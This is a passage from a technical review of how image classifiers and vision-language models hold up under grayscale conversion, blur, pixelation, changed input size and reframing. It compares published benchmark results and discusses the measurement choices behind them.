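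Twelve pretrained networks classified the same photographs. ImageNet labels are much narrower than categories such as "dog", so Burgert and colleagues added up the softmax probabilities of all labels within each category and counted an answer as correct only if the right category's total was more than 50%. The last column below is the product of the first two.

| Observer | Accuracy in colour | Relative accuracy in grey | Accuracy in grey |
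|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 0.999 | 96.8% |
| CLIP | 93.6% | 0.984 | 92.1% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.0% | 0.969 | 91.1% |
| Vision transformer | 92.9% | 0.977 | 90.8% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1% | 0.948 | 88.3% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 95.4% | 0.924 | 88.1% |
| EfficientNet | 85.6% | 0.987 | 84.5% |
| ConvMixer | 87.4% | 0.891 | 77.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 88.1% | 0.859 | 75.7% |

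People lost essentially no accuracy when colour was removed. CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, lost only slightly more. The standard ResNet-50 lost about 8% of its accuracy, and MobileNetV3, a small network built for phones, lost 14%.

Colour may still help people in ways this test could not show, because their accuracy was close to the maximum in both conditions and the test did not compare how quickly they answered. Singh and colleagues describe earlier psychological experiments in which people named objects fastest in their natural colours, more slowly in grey, and slowest in wrong colours. In those experiments, colour helped with natural objects such as fruits but had little effect on man-made ones such as aeroplanes, which matches the pattern in GoogLeNet.

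Relative accuracy can make a network look more robust than it is. EfficientNet has the highest relative accuracy of the twelve networks, 0.987, but the lowest accuracy in colour, possibly because its developers trained it on 456-pixel images and the test photographs measured 224 pixels. Modern training, with stronger augmentation and a longer schedule, raised ResNet-50's relative accuracy from 0.924 to 0.948, but only because the modern version did worse in colour. Both versions got about 88% of the grey photographs right.

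The 50% threshold also affects the results. Burgert and colleagues repeated the test for three networks, this time taking the category with the highest total as the answer. The standard ResNet-50's relative accuracy rose from 0.924 to 0.944 and ConvNeXtV2's from 0.969 to 0.984. So some of the measured loss came from images where the right category fell below 50% but still had the highest total.

Colour mattered less than texture or shape for most networks. The standard ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy without colour, 80% with texture smoothed away, and 28% with the photograph shuffled in 6 × 6 tiles. A separate analysis of ImageNet's 1,000 classes gave the same ranking on average, but 22% of classes depended more on colour than on texture.

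The classes with unusually strong colour dependence included sunglass, ladle, coffeepot and chain, which have no typical colour. Chance may explain some of these, since ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class. Overlapping labels are another possible reason. Alsallakh and colleagues point out that ImageNet has both a "sunglass" and a "sunglasses" class, so a slight change in the scores can flip the answer from one to the other.

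### Why the cost is small in some tests and large in others

On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-34's accuracy falls from 73.9% to 62.5% in grayscale, a relative accuracy of 85%. Its proportional loss is roughly twice that of Burgert and colleagues' standard ResNet-50. Several features of the 16-category test reduce the loss.

Tests with broad categories can hide errors caused by removing colour. Suppose a network gives a colour photograph of a golden retriever 70% for "golden retriever" and 20% for "Labrador retriever". In grayscale, it might give 40% and 45%. That makes its answer wrong in a test with 1,000 classes, but in a test with 16 categories the answer is still right, because the total for "dog" has only dropped from 90% to 85%. The colour of coats, plumage and petals often distinguishes similar classes, so a test with broad categories misses much of colour's contribution.

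The standard categories include no food, although GoogLeNet's losses were largest on fruits, vegetables and dishes. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) gives the full list, which has eleven man-made objects (airplane, bicycle, boat, bottle, car, chair, clock, keyboard, knife, oven and truck) and five kinds of animal (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant).

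Burgert and colleagues used easy photographs, mostly those that a pretrained ResNet-50 classified most confidently. They added others by hand only for airplanes, knives and ovens, where there were too few. Removing colour has to change the scores a great deal to overturn a correct label with a probability of 99%, but only slightly to overturn one that leads by 40% to 35%. The selection also favours the ResNet-50 family in the colour condition, which is probably why the standard ResNet-50 has the highest colour accuracy of the twelve networks.

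Subramanian and colleagues provide some evidence on how much this selection matters. Before an experiment that added noise to grey images, they tested how the conversion to grey affected 88 pretrained networks. They drew 1,100 photographs from the same 16 categories, but at random rather than by confidence. They describe the loss from removing colour, and then from reducing contrast to 20% of the original, as very small for 76 of the networks. If losses are also small with random photographs, the broad categories probably matter more than the choice of easy photographs.

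This check also has a selection effect, because it includes only the 76 networks that scored above 50% on the low-contrast grey images and leaves out those that did worst. The twelve excluded networks include AlexNet, three BagNets and three ResNet-50s trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool a network. Some of these may have failed because of the reduced contrast rather than the missing colour.

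Training can reduce the loss of accuracy. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with random changes to hue, saturation, contrast and brightness. On flowers, this raised grey accuracy from 64.8% to 78.8% and left colour accuracy at about 97%. Randomly switching the colour channels as well, then fine-tuning again on normal photographs, raised grey accuracy to 85.4%. The same treatment raised grey accuracy on birds from 31.0% to 45.4%, but colour accuracy dropped from 77.4% to 71.5% because the network lost some useful colour information.

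A single figure for the grayscale loss of ResNet-50 therefore means little unless it is reported with the classes and the training recipe. The broad test is useful for judging whether a security camera can tell a car from a dog at night. CUB-200, on which a pretrained network lost 60% of its accuracy without colour, is a better guide for someone sorting old black-and-white photographs of birds by species.

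### Medical images, satellite images and faces

Burgert and colleagues also compared three fields. They trained ResNet-50 on five medical and five satellite or aerial datasets, and fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained versions on ordinary photographs. Since the datasets have different numbers of classes, they rescaled the accuracies as

(A_grey − A_chance) / (A_colour − A_chance),

which gives 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the network is only guessing. On a dataset with four classes, for example, a drop from 85% to 55% gives (55 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 0.5, although plain relative accuracy would be 0.65.

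Ordinary photographs lost only a little under this measure, but most of the medical datasets lost a lot. Colour matters in diagnosing skin lesions and in stained tissue, where the dyes show the type of cell or structure. Chest X-rays were the exception because they are already grey. Satellite and aerial images also lost noticeably, which surprised Burgert and colleagues. They suggest that colour is closely tied to land cover, as in green forests.

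Part of the gap between fields may come from training, since the medical and satellite networks started from random weights. Singh and colleagues had found that such networks depend more on colour, and Burgert and colleagues saw the same when they trained on ordinary photographs from scratch. To reflect practical use, Burgert and colleagues also ran the medical and satellite tests with ImageNet-pretrained networks. The overall pattern was similar, but in some cases the satellite networks lost up to 20% less performance without texture or colour. The fields therefore do differ, but the first comparison probably exaggerates the differences for satellite images.

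Whether a network should ignore colour depends on its task. De and Pedersen note that a system for detecting plant diseases must react to slight changes in colour, while a system that deals with human faces should not, partly for reasons of fairness. Face recognition networks already seem to rely little on colour. *Our Deep CNN Face Matchers Have Developed Achromatopsia* (Bhatta, Mery and colleagues, 2023) found that networks trained on colour photographs matched faces about equally well in colour and in grey. Deeper networks trained only on grey photographs had accuracy comparable to those trained on colour.

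Grey photographs are common in face collections from the web, but Bhatta and colleagues found that their presence in the training data did not explain the result. A better explanation is that colour is a poor clue to identity, because lighting and cameras change the recorded colour of a person's skin from one photograph to the next, while the shape of the face stays the same. Colour is much more useful for tasks such as telling a lemon from a lime.

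### What a network keeps of a grey image

"Robust to grayscale" usually means only that the predicted label stays the same when colour is removed. This may be because the network never used colour, or because the rest of the image outweighed the loss of colour. The network's activations give some idea of what happens between the input and the label.

Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, measured how much converting an image to grayscale changes its embedding, the vector that CLIP compares with text descriptions. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity between a painting and its grayscale version was 0.90 for AI-generated paintings and 0.89 for paintings from the National Gallery of Art in Washington.

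Asperti calls this a relatively small displacement and concludes that colour plays a more limited role in CLIP than one might expect. That conclusion should be treated with caution, because brown and grey were the dominant colours of about 85% of the paintings, so there was little colour to remove. The embedding of a fruit stall photograph would probably move further. A similarity near 0.9 is also a bigger change than it sounds, since even paintings shrunk to 24 × 24 pixels and enlarged again kept a similarity of 0.56 to 0.63. Removing colour moved the embeddings more than shrinking the paintings to 168 pixels (0.93) and less than shrinking them to 112 (0.86 to 0.87).

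A similarity of 0.90 also does not guarantee that the label stays the same. For vectors of length 1, it corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees and a distance of √(2 − 2 × 0.90) = 0.45. If the text vectors of two labels are 0.6 apart, the gap between their scores can change by up to 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. A label that leads by 0.03 could easily change if the embedding moves towards the other label, but not if it moves in an unrelated direction. Asperti's own experiments show how much the direction matters, since barely visible changes to a painting moved its embedding substantially along the directions that separate AI-generated paintings from human ones.

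Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders and VLMs*, studied whether a network's internal description of a grey banana still contains the information that bananas are yellow. They collected photographs of 708 kinds of object, each typically one of ten colours, and converted them to grayscale. They also equalised each image's brightness histogram, which spreads its grey levels more evenly, so that overall brightness would not reveal the colour. They then ran the images through five image encoders, including CLIP.

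Chen and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict an object's typical colour from weighted sums of each encoder's internal numbers. They tested it only on kinds of object it had not seen in training, so it could not succeed by memorising that bananas are yellow. It had to rely on what a grey banana has in common with, say, a grey lemon.

At the best layer of each encoder, the probes got 40% to 44% of the colours right from grey images. Always guessing white, the most common colour, would give 14%. With the colour photographs, accuracy was 33 to 40 points higher. Recoloured photographs were used to check whether the grey images still held traces of their original colours. Once these pictures were converted to grey, the probes could not recover the new colour, such as blue for a strawberry. They predicted the object's typical colour about as well from the recoloured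 pictures as from the originals.

So the encoders hold some information about an object's usual colour even when the image is grey. This probably does little to help them recognise the object, because they derive it from the same grey shapes and textures that recognition uses. Object recognition also got worse on grey images in the same experiment. In the later layers of most encoders, the predicted colour matched the typical colour of the object a second probe named in about 55% to 65% of cases, even when that object was wrong. A probe also shows only that the information is present in a simple form, not that the network uses it.

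Chen and colleagues also tested three vision-language models, Molmo, mPLUG-Owl and PaliGemma, on grey pictures. The models named the object correctly 53% to 61% of the time, but when asked what colour the object in the picture was, they correctly answered "gray" only 15% to 23% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may answer with the colour they associate with the object, or be biased towards certain answers. A correct label for a grey image is therefore weak evidence that a model has detected that the colour is missing.

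## Controlled tests with resolution and scale changed

Three different changes are called "low resolution", and each needs its own experiment. Most experimenters take a few trained networks, keep the weights fixed and change one setting at a time. The accuracy losses they report range from almost nothing to more than 60 points. The size of the loss depends partly on the operation and partly on whether the experimenters adjusted the network to each new setting.

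### Blur and pixelation

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested how blur affects classification by four convolutional networks: a version of AlexNet, VGG-CNN-S, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten per class, and applied Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels. They varied the blur's width σ from 1 to 9 pixels.

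All four networks lost a lot of accuracy even at moderate blur. VGG-16, for example, recognised a Persian cat in the original photograph but classified it as a toy poodle at σ = 2. JPEG compression, which also discards fine detail, did little harm until the quality setting fell below 10 out of 100.

Blurring a 224-pixel image with a Gaussian of width σ pixels removes roughly as much detail as shrinking the image to 84/σ pixels and enlarging it again. The blur halves the contrast of a stripe pattern with 0.187/σ cycles per pixel, or 42/σ cycles across the image, and a thumbnail needs two pixels per cycle to hold that pattern. By this measure, σ = 2 is about equivalent to a 42-pixel thumbnail and σ = 9 to a 9-pixel one. The match is loose because Gaussian blur weakens fine patterns gradually instead of cutting them off. Blurring a large photograph before resizing it to 224 pixels would also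 remove less detail than this. Still, most of the range of blur widths is probably harsher than a 64-pixel thumbnail.

Dodge and Karam suggest that blur removes the textures that networks look for. They compared VGG-16's responses to sharp and blurred versions of a cat photograph and found that the differences were slight in the first convolutional layer but grew large by the last. This illustrates their explanation but, with only one photograph, doesn't establish it. They also intended blur to simulate small or distant objects, but it does so only partly because a blurred object keeps its full size.

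Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned such tests into a standard benchmark called ImageNet-C. It applies 15 common corruptions (standard synthetic degradations such as noise, blur and fog) to the ImageNet validation photographs, each at five severities. One of them is pixelation, the result of enlarging a low-resolution image, so it belongs with the downsample-and-restore tests. The benchmark's score for each corruption is the corruption error,

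CE = 100 × Σ_s E_s(network) / Σ_s E_s(AlexNet),

where E_s is the share of wrong answers at severity s. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

| Network | Error on normal images | CE, pixelation | CE, defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 107 | 92 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 102 | 89 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 85 | 82 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 80 | 84 |
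| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 77 | 75 |

VGG-11 made 29% fewer errors than AlexNet on normal images but 7% more on pixelated ones. Batch normalisation, which standardises the activations between layers, lowered VGG-19's error on normal images by only 1.8 points but cut its error score on pixelated ones from 102 to 85. Accuracy on normal images was a poor guide to accuracy on pixelated ones, at least among these older networks.

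Corruption error includes the mistakes a network makes on clean images, so it does not measure how much accuracy the network loses to corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore computed a second version that subtracts each network's clean error first. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, this version showed no real improvement from AlexNet to ResNet, so the newer networks classified more corrupted images correctly mainly because they were more accurate in general.

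Newer models do better on degraded images, though few results isolate pixelation. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), AlexNet classified 26.5% of pixelated images correctly, and a ResNet-50 pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled images, classified 49.7%. Both did worse on motion blur, at 13.0% and 39.2%. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), a simulated frosted-glass effect reduced a large CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy by 9.4%. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces a later DINO transformer that was the most accurate on ImageNet-C among the pretrained networks compared there. That score combines all the corruptions, so the result could reflect noise and fog more than pixelation.

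Severity 5, the harshest setting of ImageNet-C, may not be a fair test of a classifier. CLIP's accuracy fell most at this level, but *SwordBench* (2026) leaves it out of its evaluation because the degradation often hides the object. Any classifier would probably make some errors there.

### Smaller inputs

Before building ResFormer, Tian and colleagues tested how a transformer performs at input sizes it was not trained on. They fine-tuned copies of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, at 96, 128, 224, 288 and 384 pixels. They then tested each copy at sizes from 80 to 576 pixels, interpolating the position embeddings to fit each new grid.

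The copy trained at 384 pixels, which lost 6.18 points at 224, fell below 30% accuracy at 160. DeiT-S trained at 224 pixels scores 75.6% on 160-pixel images. The small images therefore had enough detail for a network of the same design to label three quarters of them correctly, and nearly all of the 384-pixel copy's loss came from a mismatch with its training.

The next table shows two transformers trained at 224 pixels and tested without adjustment. The second, ResFormer-S-224, is about the same size as DeiT-S but replaces the interpolated embeddings with position codes that it computes for each grid, partly with small convolutions.

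| Input size | Patches | DeiT-S | ResFormer-S-224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 6 × 6 | 17.6% | 57.8% |
| 112 | 7 × 7 | 54.3% | 66.4% |
| 128 | 8 × 8 | 67.0% | 71.4% |
| 160 | 10 × 10 | 75.6% | 77.0% |
| 224 | 14 × 14 | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| 288 | 18 × 18 | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| 384 | 24 × 24 | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| 512 | 32 × 32 | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| 640 | 40 × 40 | 63.9% | 73.3% |

DeiT-S's accuracy falls gradually at first, then drops 37 points between 112 and 96 pixels, even though the grid loses only one row and one column. At 96 pixels, the input is 43% of the model's training size. The copy trained at 384 pixels breaks down at a similar proportion, 42%, when tested at 160 pixels. The input's size relative to the training size seems to matter more than its number of pixels.

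The two transformers also help to explain why Liu and colleagues found that position codes made little difference at 160 pixels. At that size DeiT-S loses 4.2 points and ResFormer-S-224 loses 3.8, but at 96 pixels DeiT-S loses 62 and ResFormer-S-224 loses 23. ResFormer's new position codes are probably responsible for most of the gap at 96 pixels, although its added convolutions also give it another way to combine neighbouring patches.

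A version of ResFormer trained at 128 pixels scored 70.3% on 96-pixel images, less than 10 points below DeiT-S on full-size images. So at most about 10 of the 62 points that DeiT-S lost can be due to missing detail, and training at several sizes recovers some of those 10.

At 128 pixels, DeiT-S keeps 84% of its accuracy, about the same as the 85% for the ResNet-50 in Touvron and colleagues' test-size sweep. At smaller sizes it does much worse, keeping 22% at 96 pixels, while the ResNet-50 kept 38% even at 64. The two models' training recipes differ, so this is only weak evidence that convolutional networks in general cope better with very small inputs.

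### Larger inputs and refitted output layers

The accuracy of some newer models seems to change little with input size. In *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of DINOv3 and its predecessor DINOv2 as comparisons for a new transformer design. DINOv3-B, a mid-sized version, scored 83.56% on ImageNet at 256 pixels, 84.14% at 384, 84.15% at 512 and 84.08% at 768. DINOv2 uses 14-pixel patches, so its input sizes ran from 252 to 770 pixels, and its scores were equally stable. No model's scores varied by more than 1.5 points, and the largest models' scores varied by less than 0.4.

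These figures measure something different from the DeiT-S sweep. Song and colleagues kept the pretrained networks fixed but trained a new output layer for every model at every input size. If a larger input shifts the network's final activations, the new layer can learn to compensate. The test therefore shows that the activations still hold the information needed to name the object, but not that a finished classifier would keep its accuracy if a user changed the input size.

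The sweep also never goes below 252 pixels, so it doesn't test small images. Inputs above 384 pixels add little real detail because ImageNet photographs average 405 pixels in height. The test preparation resizes the shorter side to 1.125 times the input size, which is 432 pixels for an input of 384 and 864 for an input of 768. At the largest size, most photographs are enlarged to about twice their original dimensions. The main changes are that objects look larger and the number of 16-pixel patches rises from 256 to 2,304.

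Those changes can still reduce accuracy a lot. DeiT-S fell from 80.0% at 288 pixels to 63.9% at 640. The DINO models clearly handle large grids better. Their new output layers, broader pretraining and (in DINOv3) rotary position codes could each explain this, and the sweep does not separate their effects.

Liu and colleagues trained the DINOv3 architecture from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes at 224 pixels, then tested it at other sizes without refitting anything. Averaged over four training runs, the version with rotary codes scored 60.1% at 160 pixels, 68.1% at 224, 71.3% at 320 and 70.2% at 416. Larger inputs improved accuracy, as they did for ResNet-50, but a modest reduction in size lowered it by 8 points. A DINOv3 model pretrained on far more images might lose less, but the architecture alone does not prevent the loss.

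Liu and colleagues also trained a version without position codes, with the extra task of predicting each patch's place in the image. It scored 72.3% at 224 pixels and 60.1% at 160, so it kept 83% of its accuracy at the smaller size. The rotary version kept 88%, but only because it scored lower at 224 pixels; the two had the same accuracy at 160.

### Enlarged and reframed objects

The remaining tests keep the input size fixed and change how much of the photograph fills it. Hu and Shi (2022), in *Impact of Scaled Image on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, trimmed 6 to 60 pixels from the height and width of 50,000 photographs and stretched each one back to its original size. Accuracy fell steadily in all six networks they tested. At the largest trim, a ResNet dropped from 85.8% to 75.0% and AlexNet from 71.6% to 58.6%. The ResNet's reported score of 88.33% at 18 pixels breaks the pattern,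 but the neighbouring scores are 83.94% and 82.58%, so it is probably a misprint for 83.33%.

The size of these losses is uncertain. AlexNet scored 71.6% on untouched images, far above its usual validation score of about 56%, which suggests that many of the photographs came from the training set. The magnification also depends on the photograph. Trimming 60 pixels from a 224-pixel image enlarges its contents 1.37 times, but the same trim enlarges the contents of a 500 × 375 photograph only 1.14 times in width and 1.19 times in height.

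The operation also enlarges the object, removes the margins and softens the picture all at once, which mixes their effects. Removing 6 pixels barely changes the scale, yet the networks lost 0.8 to 1.4 points, roughly two to three times as much as they lost from the next 6 pixels. Part of the loss is therefore probably a fixed effect of the softening caused by resampling. This would also help explain why Touvron and colleagues' ResNet-50 improved when they enlarged its input from 224 to 288 pixels. They kept the same part of the photograph and took extra detail from the original, whereas Hu and Shi cut off the margins and added no detail.

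Taesiri and colleagues varied the framing far more widely. They resized each photograph to 36 sizes, with the shorter side between 10 and 1,024 pixels, and cut a 224-pixel window at nine positions in each, which gave 324 framings per photograph. They counted a photograph as correct if at least one framing produced the right label, and repeated the count with the 36 most useful framings.

| Classifier | Standard framing | Best of 36 framings | Best of 324 framings |
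|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.1% | 3.6% | 32.4% |
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/32) | 75.8% | 95.1% | 97.2% |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 94.2% | 96.8% |

For 87% of the photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, at least one framing produced a correct label. When more labels were accepted as correct, the vision transformer reached 98.9% accuracy, and only 0.39% of the photographs were misclassified by every ImageNet-trained network in every framing. Many of those were dark or blurry, or showed an object that was blocked from view or in a rare form.

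This is an upper limit rather than an achievable accuracy, because choosing the best framing requires knowing the answer. Luck also plays a larger part than the guessing row suggests. A network that gives two breeds of retriever similar scores will probably name each in at least one of 324 framings, and so counts as correct whichever of the two is in the picture. Applying a single rule to all photographs improves accuracy much less. Choosing the best test size raised the accuracy of Touvron and colleagues' ResNet-50 by only 1.4 points. A central zoom improved all the ImageNet-trained networks that Taesiri and colleagues tested but not CLIP, which seems to need some background around the object.

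The zoom study suggests that missing pixels do not explain every error on a small image. Networks already make framing errors on full-size photographs, and a smaller input or a padded canvas changes the framing further. But the 87% figure does not carry over to low-resolution images, because the standard preparation shrinks most ImageNet photographs and zooming in restores some of the detail lost in that step. A 64-pixel thumbnail has no such detail to restore. The retraining comparison for ResNet-50 is a better guide for these images. It attributed about 70% of the loss at 64 pixels to mismatch, which includes an unknown amount of framing error as well as the effects of the changed grid and activations.

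### Which results are comparable

| Study | Operation | Network | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Karam | Gaussian blur | Four convolutional networks | σ from 1 to 9 | Steep loss from moderate blur |
| Hendrycks and Dietterich | Pixelation | ResNet-50 | Five severities | 23% fewer errors than AlexNet |
| Tian and colleagues | Smaller input | DeiT-S, trained at 384 | 384 → 224 | −6.2 points |
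| Tian and colleagues | Smaller input | DeiT-S, trained at 224 | 224 → 160 | −4.2 points |
| Tian and colleagues | Smaller input | DeiT-S, trained at 224 | 224 → 96 | −62.3 points |
| Liu and colleagues | Smaller input | DINOv3 architecture, 100 classes | 224 → 160 | −8.0 points |
| Tian and colleagues | Larger input | DeiT-S, trained at 224 | 224 → 640 | −16.0 points |
| Liu and colleagues | Larger input | DINOv3 architecture, 100 classes | 224 → 416 | +2.1 points |
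| Song and colleagues | Larger input, new output layer | DINOv3-B | 256 → 768 | +0.5 points |
| Hu and Shi | Trim and enlarge | ResNet | 60 pixels trimmed | −10.9 points |
| Taesiri and colleagues | Best of 324 framings | ResNet-50 | 10 to 1,024 pixels | +21.0 points |

The results of Tian and colleagues and Liu and colleagues are the easiest to compare, because both changed only the input size, prepared the test images in the same way and left the trained networks unchanged. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so relative accuracy is the fairer measure. At 160 pixels, it is 95% for DeiT-S and 88% for the DINOv3 architecture, which was trained on far fewer images. Touvron and colleagues' ResNet-50 sweep can also be compared with these results.

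The DINOv3-B result from Song and colleagues is comparable only with those of their other models, because each score uses its own output layer. The trimming losses probably reflect familiar training photographs, and the zoom gain requires knowing the right answer in advance, so neither is comparable with the other results. The blur and pixelation results are not comparable with each other, because one study varies σ and the other reports errors relative to AlexNet. Accuracy at fixed thumbnail sizes, as in the LR0.FM benchmark, is a better measure of lost detail.

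## Surveys of many pretrained models

In a survey, researchers run the same altered images through dozens or hundreds of released models and look for traits that the robust ones share. A controlled test changes one setting in a handful of networks, so a survey shows whether a pattern holds beyond the few that one laboratory picked. Surveys also help people choose a model to download.

Surveys are much weaker evidence about causes. Large models usually also have more training data, newer training recipes and higher accuracy on ordinary photographs, so if they lose less accuracy on thumbnails, any of these could be the reason. Models from one family share most of their design, so 66 models provide fewer than 66 independent pieces of evidence. Comparing pairs of models that differ in only one respect helps, but such pairs are scarce.

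### Sixty-six vision-language models on thumbnails

Pathak and colleagues' LR0.FM benchmark tests 66 trained versions (or "backbones") of vision-language models from ten families. The models' training sets range from 4 million to 10 billion image-text pairs. The 15 test datasets include ImageNet and four variants of it, textures, scenes, satellite images, and hard-to-distinguish categories such as aircraft types and flower species. The models classify images zero-shot, meaning without training on the dataset being tested. For ImageNet, each class vector averages 80 descriptions, one of which is "a low resolution photo of a" followed by the label.

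Because the benchmark scales each shrunken image back up to the model's usual input size, the loss comes from missing detail and the model's unfamiliarity with blurry images. The table shows the average over the 15 datasets for EVA-02-CLIP-B/16, a vision transformer with 150 million parameters.

| Image shrunk to | Average Top-1 accuracy | Share of the accuracy at 224 |
|---|---|---|
| 224 (original) | 69.6% | 100% |
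| 128 | 68.8% | 99% |
| 64 | 65.2% | 94% |
| 32 | 53.5% | 77% |
| 16 | 28.1% | 40% |

The model loses only 4.4 points on a 64-pixel thumbnail, which has about 8% of the original's pixels. Touvron and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost 47.6 points when they fed it 64-pixel inputs. The models and datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the prediction that enlarging a thumbnail before feeding it to a network usually works best.

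Accuracy at 16 pixels is sensitive to small changes in how the images are prepared. For a comparison with sharpening software, Pathak and colleagues cropped the thumbnails before enlarging them. The same model then scored 25.0% instead of 28.1% at 16 pixels, and 51.2% instead of 53.5% at 32 pixels.

The loss also depends a lot on the dataset. Models kept most of their accuracy on Caltech101, which has 101 kinds of everyday object, less on ImageNet, and least on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Many errors were near misses, such as confusing a vulture with a bald eagle or a bubble with a balloon.

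### Which models lose least

Across the 66 models, those with more parameters generally kept more of their accuracy. The nine CLIP models are the best ones for checking this because they were all trained on the same 400 million pairs. For five of these models, the table gives relative accuracy averaged over the 15 datasets.

| CLIP model | Parameters | 64 pixels | 32 pixels | 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
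| ResNet-50 | 102 million | 70.2% | 32.8% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50x64 | 623 million | 78.7% | 44.2% | 12.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 150 million | 83.4% | 53.0% | 21.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 428 million | 87.1% | 63.4% | 25.7% |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | 428 million | 85.7% | 61.1% | 24.4% |

Larger networks do better than smaller ones of the same type, but type matters more than size. On enlarged thumbnails, the smaller transformer beats a convolutional network with four times as many parameters. DeiT-S, also a transformer, did worse than a ResNet-50 when both received small input arrays. The two results are compatible because a small array gives a transformer a different patch grid from the one it was trained on, whereas an enlarged thumbnail fills the usual grid.

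**Training data.** The number of training pairs was only weakly related to robustness. SigLIP, with 10 billion pairs, and M2-Encoder, with 6 billion, did worse than several models with far fewer. Models trained on the DataComp-1B dataset generally did better than those trained on LAION-2B, which has over 500 million more pairs. Pathak and colleagues conclude that the quality of the data matters more than its quantity. They may be right, but they name as a key limitation that they did not analyse the contents of the datasets, so "quality" here means only whatever made the DataComp models better.

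Fine-tuned versions of ALBEF and BLIP were less robust on satellite images and aircraft, but the aircraft evidence is weak. An ALBEF model trained on 14 million image-text pairs scored 3.6% on full-size aircraft photographs and 1.2% on 16-pixel ones. After fine-tuning on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, it scored 6.1% and 1.6%. The fine-tuned model kept a smaller share of its accuracy (27% against 34%) but was more accurate at both sizes, and all four scores are close to the 1% expected from guessing.

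**Native input size.** Models built for 336-pixel inputs were generally less robust than their 224-pixel counterparts, by one to two points for the two ViT-L/14 models in the table. Pathak and colleagues think the likely reason is the extra enlargement from 16 to 336 pixels. A model's ratio can also fall because it does better on sharp images, even if it does no worse on thumbnails.

In EVA-02-CLIP-B/16, shrinking the images changed the outputs of the early layers most, and the difference narrowed towards the end. Pathak and colleagues' remedy, which adds trained vectors to the layers, also worked best when it started in the early layers. VGG-16 showed the opposite pattern in Dodge and Karam's test of a single cat photograph, and the difference in architecture may be one reason. When a 16-pixel thumbnail is enlarged to 224 pixels, each 16-pixel patch covers little more than one of the original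 pixels, so a transformer's first step receives almost no detail. A convolutional network's first filters mostly look for edges, which blur weakens but doesn't remove.

### How the scoring affects the ranking

In the aircraft example, Pathak and colleagues' correction for models that start close to chance cut a guessing model's relative accuracy from 37% to about 2%. A constant in the formula controls how sharply the corrected ratio, Γ, falls near chance. They chose 200, by judgement, as a middle value between 100, which would penalise models up to 20 points above chance, and 500, which would penalise only those very close to it. At 200, a model that starts 10 points above chance keeps 86% of its ratio, and one that starts 5 points above keeps 39%.

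The correction uses only the original accuracy, so it doesn't detect models that end up guessing. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, the model from the aircraft example, an ALBEF trained on 4 million pairs, fell from 19.4% to 7.7%, which is below the 10% expected from guessing. Its corrected score is still 33%. The formula that Burgert and colleagues used for their medical and satellite datasets, which subtracts chance from both accuracies, would give (7.7 − 10) / (19.4 − 10) = −24%, meaning the model kept no ability above chance. But this formula can give high scores to models that had hardly any ability to begin with. An ALBEF model trained on 14 million pairs scored 17.4% on full-size EuroSAT images and 17.3% on 16-pixel ones, so subtracting chance gives 99%, while the corrected formula gives 66%. Readers can spot such cases only by looking at the accuracies themselves.

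A second problem arises when averaging over datasets. Pathak and colleagues found that ranking the 66 models by their simple average gave nearly the same order as ranking them on ImageNet alone, with a rank correlation of 0.99 (1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders). The correlation with the EuroSAT ranking was only 0.26, so EuroSAT hardly influenced the result. They therefore used a weighted average,

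WAR = Σ_d w_d Γ_d / Σ_d w_d,

where w_d is the weight of dataset d. An optimiser chose the weights to make the final ranking agree as well as possible with the rankings on ImageNet-V2, a texture dataset, ImageNet-A and EuroSAT. EuroSAT received a weight of 1.0, ImageNet-A 0.97, aircraft 0.82 and ImageNet 0.16, while four datasets ended up at 0.01. The first three account for 62% of the total weight and ImageNet for 3%. The correlation with EuroSAT rose to 0.49, and the average correlation over all datasets fell slightly, from 0.89 to 0.87.

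The weights were tuned on the same 66 models that the score ranks, so they may not suit other models. They also come from the 16-pixel results. Pathak and colleagues found that the weights still work at 32 pixels but lose their advantage over a simple average at 64 and 128. They acknowledge that the weighted score may not reflect true robustness, and they report the simple average beside it.

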